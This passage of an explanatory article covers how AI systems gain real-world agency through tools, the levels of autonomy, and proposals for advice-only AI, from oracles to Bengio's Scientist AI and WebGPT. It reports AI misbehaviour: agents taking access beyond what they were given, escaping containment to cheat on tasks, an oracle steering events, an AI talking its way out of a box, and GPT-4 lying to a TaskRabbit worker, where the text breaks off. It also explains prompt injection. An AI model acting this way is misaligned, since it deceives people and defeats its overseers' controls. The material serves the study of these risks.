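# Whether AI developers give advanced systems real-world agency, and how common the practice is

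## What giving an AI system real-world agency means

Real-world agency is the ability of an AI system to change things outside its conversation, through tools, without a person carrying out each step. A chatbot that can only recommend flights gains this agency when a company connects it to an airline's booking system and lets it buy tickets. The people who build AI products decide whether to make such connections and how closely a person watches what happens afterwards. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) notes that companies promote autonomy as a new paradigm, while some researchers argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents.

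A system with this ability is usually called an agent, though the word has no agreed definition. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Claude's developer, Anthropic, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or calling outside services. The programmer Simon Willison, whom Anthropic quotes, adds that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

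### How a language model comes to act

A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It cannot open a web page or charge a credit card. Anthropic's guide for programmers, *How tool use works*, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Ordinary software around the model, called a scaffold, carries out the actions. The scaffold gives the model a goal, passes the model's requests to real systems and returns the results. A tool is a function that the scaffold will run when the model's output requests it.

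Booking a flight shows the mechanism. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a set of tests for customer service agents, built a simulated airline with 300 flights between 20 American cities and 2,000 existing reservations. Their agent cannot see the airline's database and can affect it only through 13 tools, six of which write to it. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) lists the tools of a later version, among them `search_direct_flight`, `book_reservation` and `cancel_reservation`. One turn of the loop would run like this:

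1. A customer types a goal: a direct economy flight from Boston to Seattle on 20 May. The scaffold sends the message to the model, along with the airline's rules and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs.
2. The model produces a tool request in place of an ordinary reply. The request consists of a tool's name, here `search_direct_flight`, and the values to fill in: two cities and a date. So far nothing has happened outside the conversation.
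3. The scaffold reads the request and runs the search on the database.
4. The scaffold adds the result, a list of flights and prices, to the conversation and sends the whole text back to the model.
5. The model produces its next output, which may be another tool request, a question to the customer or a final answer.

If the customer picks a flight, the next request is for `book_reservation`, the scaffold records the reservation, and the airline has one fewer seat to sell. The loop continues until the model's output contains no tool request or the scaffold reaches a limit its builder set, such as a maximum number of steps. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle for the GPT models, so more than one company divides the work between model and scaffold this way.

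Someone therefore has to write, or switch on, the code that carries out the model's requests. A more capable model may choose its requests better, but without that code they remain text. The company that trains the model contributes more than the model itself. Anthropic publishes standard formats for tools that run commands, edit files and control a desktop or browser, and has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with exactly those formats. For web search and some code execution, Anthropic also runs the loop on its own servers. "Developer" therefore covers both the company that trains a model and whoever builds a product around it, and either can grant agency.

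Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows, which also combine a model with tools. In an agent, the model's output determines which tool runs next and when the work is over. A workflow follows steps that a programmer put in order beforehand. For example, it might always search for flights, have the model rank them, and then show the top three.

Developers used to write custom code for each system a tool reached. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented MCP, an open standard meant to replace those separate integrations. The Model Context Protocol project compares it to a USB-C port. An MCP server is a program that offers tools in this common format. If an airline published one for its booking system, any compatible agent could use that system once the agent's user connected the two.

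The fourth step of the loop also creates a weakness, because whatever a tool returns becomes part of the text from which the model produces its next request. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads, such as a travel site, to make it act against its user's wishes. The UK AI Security Institute study *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) points out that an agent with access to the open web is more likely to meet such instructions, and that it can carry them out only if it has tools to act with.

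### Reach, autonomy and stakes

The word "agency" combines at least three properties that vary separately: what a system can access and change, how far it proceeds without a person's approval, and how serious or reversible its actions are.

An agent's reach depends on its tools. Stein sorts them into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which modify something outside the agent. In the airline example, searching for flights is perception, using a calculator is reasoning and booking is action. Reach also depends on how general each tool is. A booking tool does one job at one airline, whereas a tool that controls a web browser can in principle do whatever a person could do at the same screen. Credentials limit reach as well, since an agent with a browser still cannot open a user's private files until someone supplies the login.

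Autonomy is how much an agent does without a person's direction or approval. According to Stein, it depends on how the agent is configured, not on its tools. The most common control is the permission prompt, a request that a person approve the agent's next action before the scaffold carries it out. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, requires approval for each action by default, but users can switch to auto-approve, which lets actions go ahead without a prompt.

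A developer can also put the approval rule in the model's instructions, which is weaker. The airline policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), the successor to *τ-bench*, instructs the agent to list the details of any change and obtain an explicit "yes" before making it. In the original tests, the software rejects a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile, but it has no similar check for the customer's consent. *τ-bench* acknowledges that an agent could skip the confirmation, leave the database in the correct final state and still earn full marks. A statement that an agent "asks first" may therefore mean that the scaffold blocks unapproved actions, or only that the model has been given an instruction it usually follows.

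Stakes are harder to measure because the same tool can be used for trivial or serious actions. Stein estimates them from a US government survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people, or their employer's reputation and money. Each tool gets the rating of the occupation it supports. Anthropic instead had Claude score individual actions from 1, where an error would have no consequences, to 10, where it could do substantial harm. Reversibility is separate from stakes. A customer can often cancel a reservation but cannot unsend an email. Developers can lower the stakes without changing the tools by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what the agent can reach. Bookings in *τ-bench* have no real-world consequences because the airline is fictional.

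Two pairs of examples show how independently the three properties can vary. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that can use only a calculator but runs continuously in the background without supervision, so it has tiny reach but high autonomy. They contrast it with an agent that has many tools but deliberately seeks its user's feedback, which gives it wide reach but low autonomy. Anthropic gives a pair of examples for autonomy and stakes from its own records. Routine automated checks that a computer system is still working scored 8.0 out of 10 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while requests to move containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. The scores are Claude's own estimates, which Anthropic treats as useful only for comparison, and some of the actions may have been simulations. They are good enough to show that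 highly autonomous actions aren't necessarily dangerous and that an agent with little autonomy can still handle dangerous things.

### Five levels of autonomy

Engineers defined levels of automation long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risks of a company's in-house agents, traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work and cites the levels of driving automation as a later example. For AI agents, it adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues, who define each level by the role left to the user. To isolate autonomy, they keep the model, tools, computer and request the same at every level. The request is for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

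| Level | User's role | Who plans and acts | The same request at each level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs; the agent helps on demand | The agent suggests search terms and summarises what the user opens |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work; the user can take over at any time | The user edits the plan, hands over the reading and keeps the data analysis |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and seeks the user's views | The agent asks which literature to explore further; the user can comment or pause it |
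| 4 | Approver | The agent proceeds unless it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | The agent asks for a login and has the user confirm a format it has already chosen |
| 5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision | The agent delivers a finished report; the user has activity logs and an off-switch |

A person is "in the loop" at both level 3 and level 4, but at level 3 the user's opinions shape the work, while at level 4 the user mostly answers yes or no. Feng and colleagues worry that a bored level 4 user will approve requests without reading them. They also doubt that moving from level 4 to level 5 always changes the danger much. If an agent can earn money by itself after one click of approval, its risks are close to those of an agent that needs no click. They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, though careful development inside a sandbox may be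 justified.

Some other scales combine the breadth of a system's tasks with its freedom from supervision, a confusion that the five roles avoid. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, includes a scale that runs from a system able to do a single automated task to one that does all tasks without oversight or control. Such a scale has no place for the unsupervised calculator, which has a narrow task but no oversight.

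Feng and colleagues call autonomy "a deliberate design decision", separate from capability. Anthropic instead sees it as emerging in use from the model's behaviour, the user's habits and the product's design. Claude Code partly fits both accounts. Anthropic made approval the default and offered a way to bypass it, but users decide whether to do so, and the same product can therefore operate at several levels of autonomy on the same day. The best evidence of a developer's choice is the default setting and the highest level the product permits, since use within that range reflects users' choices.

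### Granted, mistaken and taken access

An agent can get access to a system in three ways, and only the first shows that a developer chose to give it. Granted access is what someone gives on purpose, as when the airline connects the booking tool so that the agent can sell tickets. Mistaken access comes from a configuration error. An engineer might mean to test the agent on a copy of the reservations database but connect it to the live one, and the agent then cancels real passengers' flights although nobody decided that it should be able to. Taken access is what an agent obtains against its restrictions, for instance by finding an employee's password in a file and using it to issue refunds that only human staff are allowed to issue.

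All three kinds of access can lead to the same damage, so incident reports tend to mix them. But granted access is evidence of how willing developers are to let AI systems act, while the other two are evidence of how well developers control what they have built. A company could be very cautious about granting access and still control its systems very poorly.

The distinction between granted and taken access is less clear for general-purpose tools. A developer who lets an agent run any code on an internet-connected computer has granted access to many things the developer never considered. If the agent visits an unexpected website, that access was still granted in the broad sense. The agent has taken access only if it got past a restriction.

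### Why "how common" has several answers

A percentage needs a denominator, and researchers have used at least five for AI agents: products, tools, tool calls, users and firms.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 products and includes a product only if it has "write access", the ability to change things on a computer as well as read them. Because every indexed product can act by definition, the Index can be used to compare agents' controls but not to estimate what fraction of all AI products are agents. It also leaves out systems that companies use only internally.

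Stein counts published MCP tools, so a tool that nobody installs counts the same as one that everybody installs. Weighting by downloads accounts for popularity, but downloads are an uncertain measure of use. A developer who installs a tool once may use it ten thousand times or never, and tools that run on remote servers may need no download at all.

Counting tool calls, as Anthropic does, comes closer to measuring what agents do, but it gives more weight to agents that work in many small steps. If nine agents make 10 calls a day each and one programming agent makes 910, the programming agent accounts for 91 per cent of the calls despite being only one of ten agents. Anthropic cannot easily correct for this because it has no reliable way to group separate calls from its business customers into whole sessions.

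Counting users or firms has the opposite problem, because each counts once however much it does. If the users who have ever turned on auto-approve also work the most, their share of all users can differ a good deal from the share of sessions that run under it. Staufer and colleagues cite a mid-2025 survey of 1,993 companies by the consultancy McKinsey, which counted those at least experimenting with agents. In such a count, a firm with a single pilot project adds as much as a firm with thousands of agents at work. Stein adds that surveys of users often don't separate agents from ordinary chatbots.

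The number of systems counted as having real-world agency can also change with the definition. An airline's agent that books a seat only after the customer says "yes" counts if the test is whether it has a tool for taking actions, but not if the test is whether it acts without approval.

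## Proposals to build AI that advises but does not act

Some researchers have proposed that advanced AI should supply knowledge and leave every action to people. The idea is older than today's language models and came out of debates about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The fear was that such a system would pursue a goal its makers had specified badly. A system that could only answer questions would have fewer ways to do harm.

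### Oracles and tools

The oldest version is confinement, or "boxing", in which developers would run the AI on an isolated computer and let it communicate only with a few trained people. *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, studied one such system, an Oracle AI, which acts in the world only by answering questions. It would have no robots, accounts or internet access, but people could still ask it about any subject, including how to build a new machine, and then build that machine themselves. The paper concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous.

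An AI that only answers questions can still be dangerous, partly because its answers affect the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) considers an oracle built to maximise the long-term accuracy of its predictions. Answers that made the world more predictable would raise its score, so it could steer events without using any tools. Even an honest forecast can change the outcome it predicts, as when a published election forecast affects turnout. If several different predictions would each come true once published, the AI determines which outcome occurs by choosing which prediction to give.

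Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI" in a 2012 essay. His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. In his account, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would best achieve some result, but the tool only displays the answer, while the agent carries it out. An airline's tool AI could recommend a flight, for example, but the customer would have to book it. Because programmers can separate these two steps in most software, Karnofsky thought they could do the same with a very capable AI, and that this should be the default picture of how such AI would work.

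Karnofsky didn't think a tool AI would need to be confined, since it would have no goal for confinement to frustrate. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen lists several reasons for doubt in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A summary of a plan may leave out the drawback that matters most to people, a point Gwern credits to Armstrong. Users also check a tool's advice less as they come to trust it, until they carry it out without thinking and no longer make the decision themselves.

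### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, leads the most developed recent programme of this kind. He and his colleagues divide agency into the actions available to a system, its preference for some outcomes over others, and its intelligence. They argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most such dangers. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would have no preferences about outcomes and almost no available actions. They impose both restrictions in case one fails.

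The design has two components. A world model proposes theories that could explain the available data, and gives each theory a weight according to how well it fits and how short it is:

*P*(theory | data) ∝ *P*(data | theory) × 2^(−length in bits)

An inference machine then answers a question by averaging the predictions of all the theories, using those weights. A theory that needs 10 more bits to describe than another starts with 1/1,024 of the weight, and Bengio and colleagues expect this to count against theories that contain a hidden agenda. If two theories of a chemical process are equally short and fit the data equally well, but only one predicts an explosion, the inference machine should report a 50 per cent chance of an explosion. Ordinary training can settle on either theory and produce a confident answer.

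The system would also treat "someone wrote X" and "X is true" as separate statements. Bengio and colleagues want it to explain what people write without imitating them, because imitation could reproduce their goals along with their knowledge. The system would keep no memory between questions.

Under the proposal by Bengio and colleagues, a Scientist AI could suggest experiments for people to carry out. It could also act as a guardrail for an agent, estimating the chance that each proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the risk exceeded a set threshold. It could help researchers find out whether safe superintelligent agents are possible. Bengio and colleagues would accept some narrow agents, such as self-driving cars, if their limited abilities made the risk of losing control small enough. They oppose building superintelligent general-purpose agents before anyone knows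 how to make them safe.

Bengio and colleagues also explain how a user could turn an advice-only system into an agent. The user would repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to reach some goal, and a scaffold would carry out each answer, as with the airline's booking agent. Anyone with free access to the system can do this with ordinary software, however carefully the developer trained it to give only advice. To prevent this, they propose having a second Scientist AI screen the questions and answers, but they concede that technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties.

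### A ban on full autonomy only

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, ask for much less. The authors work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They rank systems by how much of a program the model controls:

1. The model's output has no effect on what the program does next.
2. The model chooses between paths that a programmer wrote.
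3. The model chooses a tool and the values to give it.
4. The model decides which steps to take and when to stop.
5. The model writes new code and runs it.

The proposal would forbid only level 5 systems, defined as able to write and execute their own code "beyond predefined constraints". It would allow the airline agent, because people chose its 13 tools. Mitchell and colleagues reason that developers who control an agent's tools can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders, whereas an agent that writes its own tools can create security holes nobody foresaw. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and the mistake was discovered only because people compared separate warning systems.

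It is hard to tell which systems this ban would cover. A programming agent writes and runs new code, which matches the description of level 5, but it may also count as a permitted system if its code can run only inside a sandbox. Whether the ban applies therefore depends on how strong the constraints are, and Mitchell and colleagues don't specify a minimum. Their evidence is a review of research, marketing and news reports, organised under 14 values such as privacy and safety. They say they found no clear benefit of full autonomy, although in their own analysis agents become more helpful with each level, and also more efficient if they are accurate.

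### Are systems that act more useful?

Gwern's essay is the best-known case against relying on tool AI. Gwern argues that agents are more useful than tools and that learning to act makes a system more intelligent, so competition will reward people who build agents.

The argument that AI agents are more useful starts from what customers want. A driver wants to arrive, and directions are only a substitute for that. Gwern adds an argument about speed based on Amdahl's law, a computing rule that the slowest step of a process limits the gain from speeding up the others. If a person's review takes up half the time of each stock trade, even an infinitely fast computer can only double the speed. Human involvement also stops helping once the machine is much better than the person. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer assistance, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves.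 Gwern writes that by about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

The same law shows where the premise is weak. If a laboratory experiment takes three months and a scientist spends one day reviewing the plan, removing the scientist saves about 1 per cent of the time. Human approval adds little delay here, and a mistake may do great harm. Bengio and colleagues rely on such cases when they argue that much of science can benefit from AI without agents. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents in some areas. The premise is strong for fast, digital work that is easy to correct, but much weaker for slow work with irreversible results.

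### Does learning to act make AI more capable?

Gwern's more ambitious premise is that tools will be less intelligent than agents, even at answering questions. One argument for this is that an agent can always choose to only communicate, as a tool does, and can do better when other actions help. The best agent should therefore match or beat the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting is worthwhile.

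The other argument is that a system learns faster if it can choose what to learn from. On one simple classification problem, the number of random examples a learner needs to reach an error rate of ε is roughly proportional to 1/ε, but it falls to about log(1/ε) if the learner chooses its own examples. Ignoring constant factors, an error rate of one in a thousand would take 1,000 random examples or about 10 chosen ones. Gwern also points to AlphaGo, the Go program that learned to predict human moves and reached professional strength. It became superhuman only after playing against itself, because self-play took it into positions that no human game contained.

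Much of this evidence relies on a very broad definition of "action". Gwern counts a neural network as acting when it chooses which part of an image to process or how long to compute. These choices improve networks, but a chatbot with no tools can make them too, so they give a developer no reason to connect it to a bank. Scientist AI is also meant to choose informative experiments for people to perform, so an AI may keep at least some of the advantage of choosing its own data without being autonomous.

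In reply to Gwern, the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that most of the intelligence comes from training very large models to predict static data, which he considers hard to beat as a way of turning computation into ability. He describes GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, as an "intelligence forklift" that took 99.9 per cent of the computation, plus a light adapter that made it a useful chatbot. On this view, the tool supplies most of the ability and the agent is one specialised use of it. Barak doesn't deny that agents are useful or that developers will build them, and he doesn't insist on a human in every loop.

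The early history of language models supports Barak's view. They could discuss almost any subject before developers gave them tools, and they had learned mainly by predicting text that people had already written. Developments since 2024 have shifted the evidence partly back towards Gwern's view. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. OpenAI used this method for o1, a model released in 2024 that reasons at length before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek then published a clear test in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It applied reinforcement learning to a model trained on static data, rewarding correct answers and proper formatting. The model's success rate on a mathematics competition for American high-school students rose from 15.6 per cent to more than 70 per cent.

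Researchers dispute how much of that ability was new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models before and after such training. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but with many attempts the original models caught up and often solved more. This suggests that reinforcement learning had mostly made the models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach, which is close to Barak's picture. However, the tests used mostly small models, and developers have since put far more computation into reinforcement learning than they did for GPT-3.5.

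The results support a limited form of Gwern's premise: trial and error adds a lot of practical ability to a model that has first learned from static data. But DeepSeek's model was writing out mathematical reasoning, which required no access to anything outside the computer. A developer can train a model this way and still release it without action tools. Some skills, such as operating a browser, probably require practice with tools, but much of that practice can happen in a sandbox.

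The premise is a bigger problem for Scientist AI than for a simple box, because Bengio and colleagues see reinforcement learning as a source of the goals they want to avoid. Developers who give up reinforcement learning may lose some capability, and it is unknown whether the proposed alternative can make up for that. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have tried the underlying methods only on short theories in particular domains, with networks much smaller than those of leading AI models.

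### Competition and the incentive to build agents

Gwern calls a world of tool AI a highly unstable equilibrium because, if agents are more useful, only a few people need to be willing to build them. Firms and armies differ in how much risk they accept, so he expects some to choose agents and outperform the rest. Bengio and colleagues largely agree about this pressure, writing that competition between companies and between countries selects for more autonomous AI. They see global coordination as the only way to escape it, and hope countries will find it easier to agree on limits if a safer kind of AI can provide many of the same benefits.

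In his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith considered highly capable AI systems that make and carry out plans, and that model the world well enough to understand what they could do with power over people. He estimated an 80 per cent chance that there would be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems if they became possible and affordable by 2070. He expected them to be useful, and also thought that planning might appear as a by-product of training for other abilities. The estimate is his own judgement and covers only the incentives, so a law, an agreement or a developer's own caution could still prevent such systems from being built or deployed.

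Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) makes an economic case that AI tools for narrow tasks will prevail over general agents, despite the benefits of agency. Bostrom had objected to this kind of view in *Superintelligence* (2014), arguing that an economy contains too many tasks, which change too quickly, for anyone to write special software for each. General-purpose language models have so far supported Bostrom's point about breadth, though a general model can still be a tool.

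Developers have sometimes resisted competitive pressure. In February 2025, Mitchell and colleagues reported that technology companies had so far refrained from releasing agents that make purchases autonomously, because an agent connected to a bank account could drain it. The pauses that leading laboratories announced in 2026 are also hard to reconcile with the idea that developers always give in to competition. But agents will stay out of use only if every important developer holds back.

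### When the advice is to build an agent

In a blog post, *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong also argued that when a tool AI is asked how best to achieve almost any goal with the resources available, the best plan may be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. The AI is itself one of those resources, and it may be more capable than anyone else involved. This step need not be explicit in the plan, which might be a complicated scheme that has this effect, or an arrangement under which people consult the AI constantly and always do what it recommends.

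Readers of the post objected that a tool does nothing by default, so if someone tells it to suggest a plan and stop, it should stop. Armstrong answered that stopping after the suggestion does not limit what the suggestion contains. Another reader complained that he had not defined when a tool becomes an agent. Armstrong thought the two ideas were clear at the extremes but muddled in the middle, and he granted that the main question was how far his toy example applied to real systems.

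Armstrong's argument works only if the AI counts itself among the resources when it searches for a plan. Bengio and colleagues try to prevent this by leaving the AI out of the question it is asked, or by asking what would happen in a hypothetical world where its answer has no influence. A person still has to accept the plan. Armstrong therefore adds to Gwern's case by identifying another source of pressure on that person, since the tool's own advice may favour giving it more power.

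### Would withholding agency work?

Developers may give AI systems agency even if withholding it would be safe, and confinement might fail even if every developer tried it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, argue both points in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They answer the title's question with "They won't" and "It wouldn't work if they did."

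To support the prediction that developers won't try, they point to what companies already do. Laboratories connect models to the internet and let them run arbitrary code, and smaller developers attach new models to every tool they can. Another supplement, *Aren't AIs just tools?*, explains that developers build agents because users want them and investors are excited by them. It quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote in January 2025 that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year. OpenAI had connected a language model to the web as early as 2021, with WebGPT. This is good evidence that major developers chose to build agents, but it doesn't show how much access they usually give the agents or how closely people supervise them.

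The claim that confining a superintelligence would fail rests on a thought experiment. An AI may speak only to one person, Alice, who hopes to get revolutionary technology from it. To build what it describes, Alice must take many steps she doesn't understand, so the AI acts through her. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI unable to affect the world is safe but useless, and that using it removes the safety. Yudkowsky also recalls an experiment in which he played a confined AI in a private chat and persuaded the other player to let him out, winning a $20 bet.

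One role-play between two people is very weak evidence about superintelligence. The Alice argument is better, but it assumes that she can't check what she receives. For some problems, checking an answer is far easier than finding it. A computer can verify a formal mathematical proof line by line, no matter what produced it. Gwern notes that Bostrom made a similar point about oracles. Confinement could be useful where reliable checks exist. It would offer much less protection against a new drug or an unfamiliar machine, whose dangers might appear only after people used it.

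Bengio writes in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) that agents escaped containment that year to cheat on assigned tasks. These agents already had tools and were working towards goals, and they took access that their developers had not given them. The escapes show that some developers' barriers were too weak for their agents. An oracle that could only send text to a user would have found it much harder to escape.

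If developers give AI systems agency only because it is profitable, a law or treaty could in principle restrict AI to an advisory role and make people safer. But if a superintelligent adviser could do as much harm through the person it advises as by acting directly, that law would not be enough. The remaining options would be to make the AI's goals safe or not to build it.

### What LawZero has produced

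In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit that is developing Scientist AI. It started with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). In 2026, the Canadian and German governments added 300 million Canadian dollars, as BetaKit reported in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. LawZero planned to spend the money on more researchers, an office in Berlin and its own computing infrastructure in Canada.

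In July 2026 LawZero published its main technical result to that point, a mathematical safety case for a "disinterested" predictor. The central idea is that training should reward the system only for how well its theories explain the data, never for what its answers cause in the world. Serious harm would require the system to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many separate answers, and nothing in the training would push it towards that. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) argues that, under stated conditions, this method is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system. The result depends on those conditions holding, and a proof about a training method can't show that the method will produce a predictor able to compete with the best commercial models. In November 2026 Be Giant was still describing Scientist AI as under construction.

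The programme also allows for action. LawZero says that when the broader system needs to search or use tools, separate code that people can inspect will do so, and a guardrail will withhold any answer it rates as too risky. BetaKit describes the main use of Scientist AI as monitoring other companies' agents. Both plans keep the predictor itself free of goals but assume that people will connect AI to the world anyway. Bengio no longer relies on a safer alternative alone. In an interview with CBS News, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he said he wanted companies, governments and laboratory employees to stop developing ever more capable systems.

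## From WebGPT to ChatGPT plugins, 2021 to 2023

OpenAI began connecting its language models to the internet while researchers debated whether AI should only give advice. In December 2021 it published WebGPT, whose text browser could only search and read. By March 2023 it was letting some ChatGPT users connect the chatbot to shops and travel companies.

### What WebGPT could do

WebGPT was a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with extra training in answering questions by searching the web. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, gave the model a browser that accepted a short list of commands:

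- send a query to Microsoft's Bing search engine
- follow a link on the current page
- find a piece of text on the page
- quote a passage, which the software saved as a reference
- scroll, return to the top of the page or go back to the previous one
- stop browsing, then either write an answer or skip the question as nonsensical or controversial

The software ignored any other output. The model received only text, and its only record of earlier steps was a summary that the software supplied each time. It had no command for filling in a form, so it could not log in to an account, post a comment or buy anything.

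OpenAI wanted WebGPT to give longer, more accurate answers that people could check. GPT-3 often invented facts, and it is easier to judge whether a quoted source supports a claim than to judge whether the claim is true without one. Contractors recorded about 6,000 examples of people researching questions in the browser and made about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers. OpenAI used the comparisons to train a second model to predict which answers the contractors would prefer. The best version of WebGPT produced 64 answers to each question and kept the one the second model scored highest.

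Human judges preferred WebGPT's answers to the contractors' own 56 per cent of the time, and to the most popular Reddit answers 69 per cent of the time. The figures don't isolate what web access contributed, because the human feedback also improved the answers.

### How OpenAI described the risk

WebGPT used the live web both during and after training. To illustrate the danger, Nakano and colleagues wrote that if the model could fill in forms, it might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer. The contractors would never have demonstrated this, but if the model succeeded at it once by accident, reinforcement learning could lead it to do so regularly.

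"WebGPT: Browser-assisted question-answering with human feedback" described the actual risk from the model's web access as very low because the model could only query Bing and follow existing links. The paper said a capable enough system might turn even that into wider access, but WebGPT seemed far from able to do so. It argued that developers of later models should require stronger proof of safety the more capable a model is before giving it web access, even for training. It also suggested "tripwire" tests to catch exploitative behaviour early.

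In its announcement, OpenAI stressed that the browser "does not allow full web access". It acknowledged that following links can have side effects, and said it was working on internal safeguards because the risk would grow as its models became more capable. It didn't specify what proof a more capable model would need or who would judge that proof.

The side effects occur because a website can change data when someone merely opens a link. A browser normally asks for a page with a message called a GET request and usually submits a form with one called a POST request. Under web standards, a GET request should only read data, but each site's programmer decides what the server does on receiving one. If a photo site deletes a picture whenever someone opens the link marked "delete", a program that follows every link on the page will delete every picture there without submitting a form. Browsers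 that loaded links in advance to save time caused this kind of trouble, logging users out or deleting their files. Most such links work only for logged-in users, and WebGPT could not log in, so it had little opportunity to cause this damage.

### Was the model "out of the box"?

On LessWrong, a web forum where people had long debated confining AI, or "boxing" it, a reader asked whether OpenAI had just let an AI out of the box. The reader thought access to the open internet was the usual test. One reply was that OpenAI had not yet built anything general enough for the question to matter. Another was that the organisations likely to build very advanced AI don't practise boxing, so nobody should count on it. WebGPT was certainly not isolated enough to count as the kind of oracle that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom studied in 2012, but it had far fewer ways to affect the world than a person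 with an ordinary browser.

A longer dispute took place in the comments on *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, a post that listed WebGPT among the company's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A critic there accepted that connecting GPT-3 to the web was not risky in itself but objected to the direction of the research. Training a model by reinforcement learning on the internet would reward it for acting where many effects are permanent and supervision is difficult. The critic expected other developers to follow OpenAI and thought it should set an example by restricting access despite the drawbacks.

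Jacob Hilton, one of WebGPT's creators, had already defended the work in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*. He argued that more capable systems need less access to cause harm, so only very heavy restrictions would add much safety, and these would make research expensive. He preferred to monitor the models and discover bad behaviour while the stakes were low. However, he recommended careful thought before anyone trained a model on tasks that require real-world side effects. The critic thought Hilton's premise was a reason to restrict access more, since it implied that even a little access is dangerous.

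Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Nakano and colleagues credit with helping to suggest the project, defended it more strongly. He preferred a less intelligent model with more access to a more intelligent one with less, because he thought the main danger came from models that deceive people or work in ways people don't understand. He argued that an AI able to cause a catastrophe with a browser could probably cause one without it, so relying on confinement would be fragile, because one leak could be disastrous. He also thought that if a successor to WebGPT cheated during training, researchers would learn a lot with almost no downside. He conceded that publishing such an impressive project might speed up the whole field, and that this harm could conceivably outweigh the benefits.

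The critic's description of the training was only partly accurate. OpenAI tried reinforcement learning but left it out of the versions used in its main tests, because it added little once the software could choose the best of many answers. The prediction that others would follow has proved more accurate. When OpenAI added web browsing to ChatGPT 15 months after WebGPT, it cited WebGPT as one of the projects that had motivated the feature. But developers might well have gone in this direction anyway, since researchers at Facebook had connected a language model to a search engine six months before WebGPT, although their model could not follow links. The two sides agreed that WebGPT itself posed little danger, but disagreed about whether restricting such a weak model would have taught developers a useful habit or given them false confidence.

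### GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano had founded. ARC tested whether an agent built on the model could acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to obstacles, because such an agent might be hard to shut down. It also tested Anthropic's Claude, according to METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023). In GPT-4's system card, which describes the model's risks and safety tests, OpenAI reported that ARC had found the early versions ineffective at replicating autonomously.

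One run became famous because the model lied to a stranger. ARC Evals, the centre's testing team, later published a transcript. The agent was trying to use 2Captcha, a paid service that solves the CAPTCHA puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs. Opening an account required solving a CAPTCHA, so the text at the start of the run included an instruction to hire a person through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. ARC had supplied the login for a TaskRabbit account, and the agent also had an email account, a phone number, a false name and a debit card with a $250 balance.

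The agent had no working browser. The model wrote commands such as "click on Log in", and a researcher carried them out and described the resulting page in text. When a command was ambiguous, the researcher interpreted it generously. The run then went as follows:

1. The agent posted a job offering $20 and chose a worker, who created the account.
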